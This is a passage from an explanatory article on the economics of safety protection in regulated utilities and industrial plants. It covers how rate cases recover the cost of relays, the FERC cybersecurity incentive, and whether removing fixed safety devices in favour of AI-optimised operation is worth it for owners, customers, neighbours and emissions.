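A regulated utility can often charge its customers for protection. In a rate case, a public utility commission decides how much revenue the utility may collect. That revenue usually covers running costs, equipment's gradual loss of value, and a return on the money still invested in that equipment.

The small utility paid $240,000 for its 80 relays. If they last 20 years and the commission allows a 9% return (an invented rate), then in the first year customers pay $12,000 for the loss in value and $21,600 as a return. With 50,000 customers, the total is about 67 cents each. If the commission decides that the relays were unnecessary, the shareholders pay for them instead. Commissions find such spending hard to judge, as Bochman told Buntz, so a cautious utility may prefer equipment that a mandatory standard already requires.

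This sum doesn't include false trips. If a relay falsely disconnects a factory for a day, the factory may bear most of the $1 million loss, so the utility has less reason than its customers to care how often that happens.

Many regulatory commissions let utilities pass fuel costs on to customers. If an AI controller saved such a utility $1.2 million in fuel by running a plant closer to its limits, most of the gain would go to customers. Shareholders would therefore have little reason to remove protection to get it, unlike the owners of an unregulated chemical plant, who would keep the savings.

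The US government has also tried to make security spending more attractive. Under a rule that FERC adopted in 2023, utilities can ask to treat some voluntary cybersecurity spending as an investment and earn a return on it for up to five years. FERC approved in advance some types of spending on sharing threat information and monitoring networks. A utility that wanted the incentive for a hardwired relay would have to convince FERC that the relay qualified, and it couldn't claim the incentive for a device that was already mandatory.

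### When protection costs more than it saves

Fixed devices can cost society, as well as the owner, more than they save. In the base case, if an attack were practically impossible, keeping the switch and the valve would cost $1.2 million a year in lost output and prevent $495,000 of expected harm. A regulator that required them would waste $705,000 a year that could probably prevent more harm elsewhere.

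Customers may pay part of that cost. If the plant makes 100,000 tonnes of product a year (also invented), the lost $1.2 million is $12 a tonne. A single plant that competes with many others can't add this to its price, so its owner bears it. If a rule requires the same devices at every plant, competitors all have the same cost and customers will probably pay most of it.

Protection can also increase energy use and emissions. Suppose running closer to the limit would avoid 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and each tonne does $100 of damage. Society's gain from removing the devices then rises by $100,000, and its break-even chance of attack rises from 0.14% to 0.16%. False trips can add emissions too, because many plants burn off gas when they shut down.

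Optimization can lower or raise a plant's emissions. The AI controller on the factory's compressed-air system saved energy by lowering the pressure, but a plant that uses its extra room to produce more will usually emit more in total. An assessor should work out which case applies before counting an emissions benefit.

Removing protection can benefit society overall and still leave the neighbours worse off. In the base case without attacks, the owner gains about $1.1 million a year and everyone else bears $396,000 of added risk. The owner could compensate them in full and still keep $705,000. If 4,000 households bore half of the added risk, each household's share would be about $50 a year. For most of them, that is too little to justify hiring an engineer or fighting the change, and they may not know that the owner has removed a valve.
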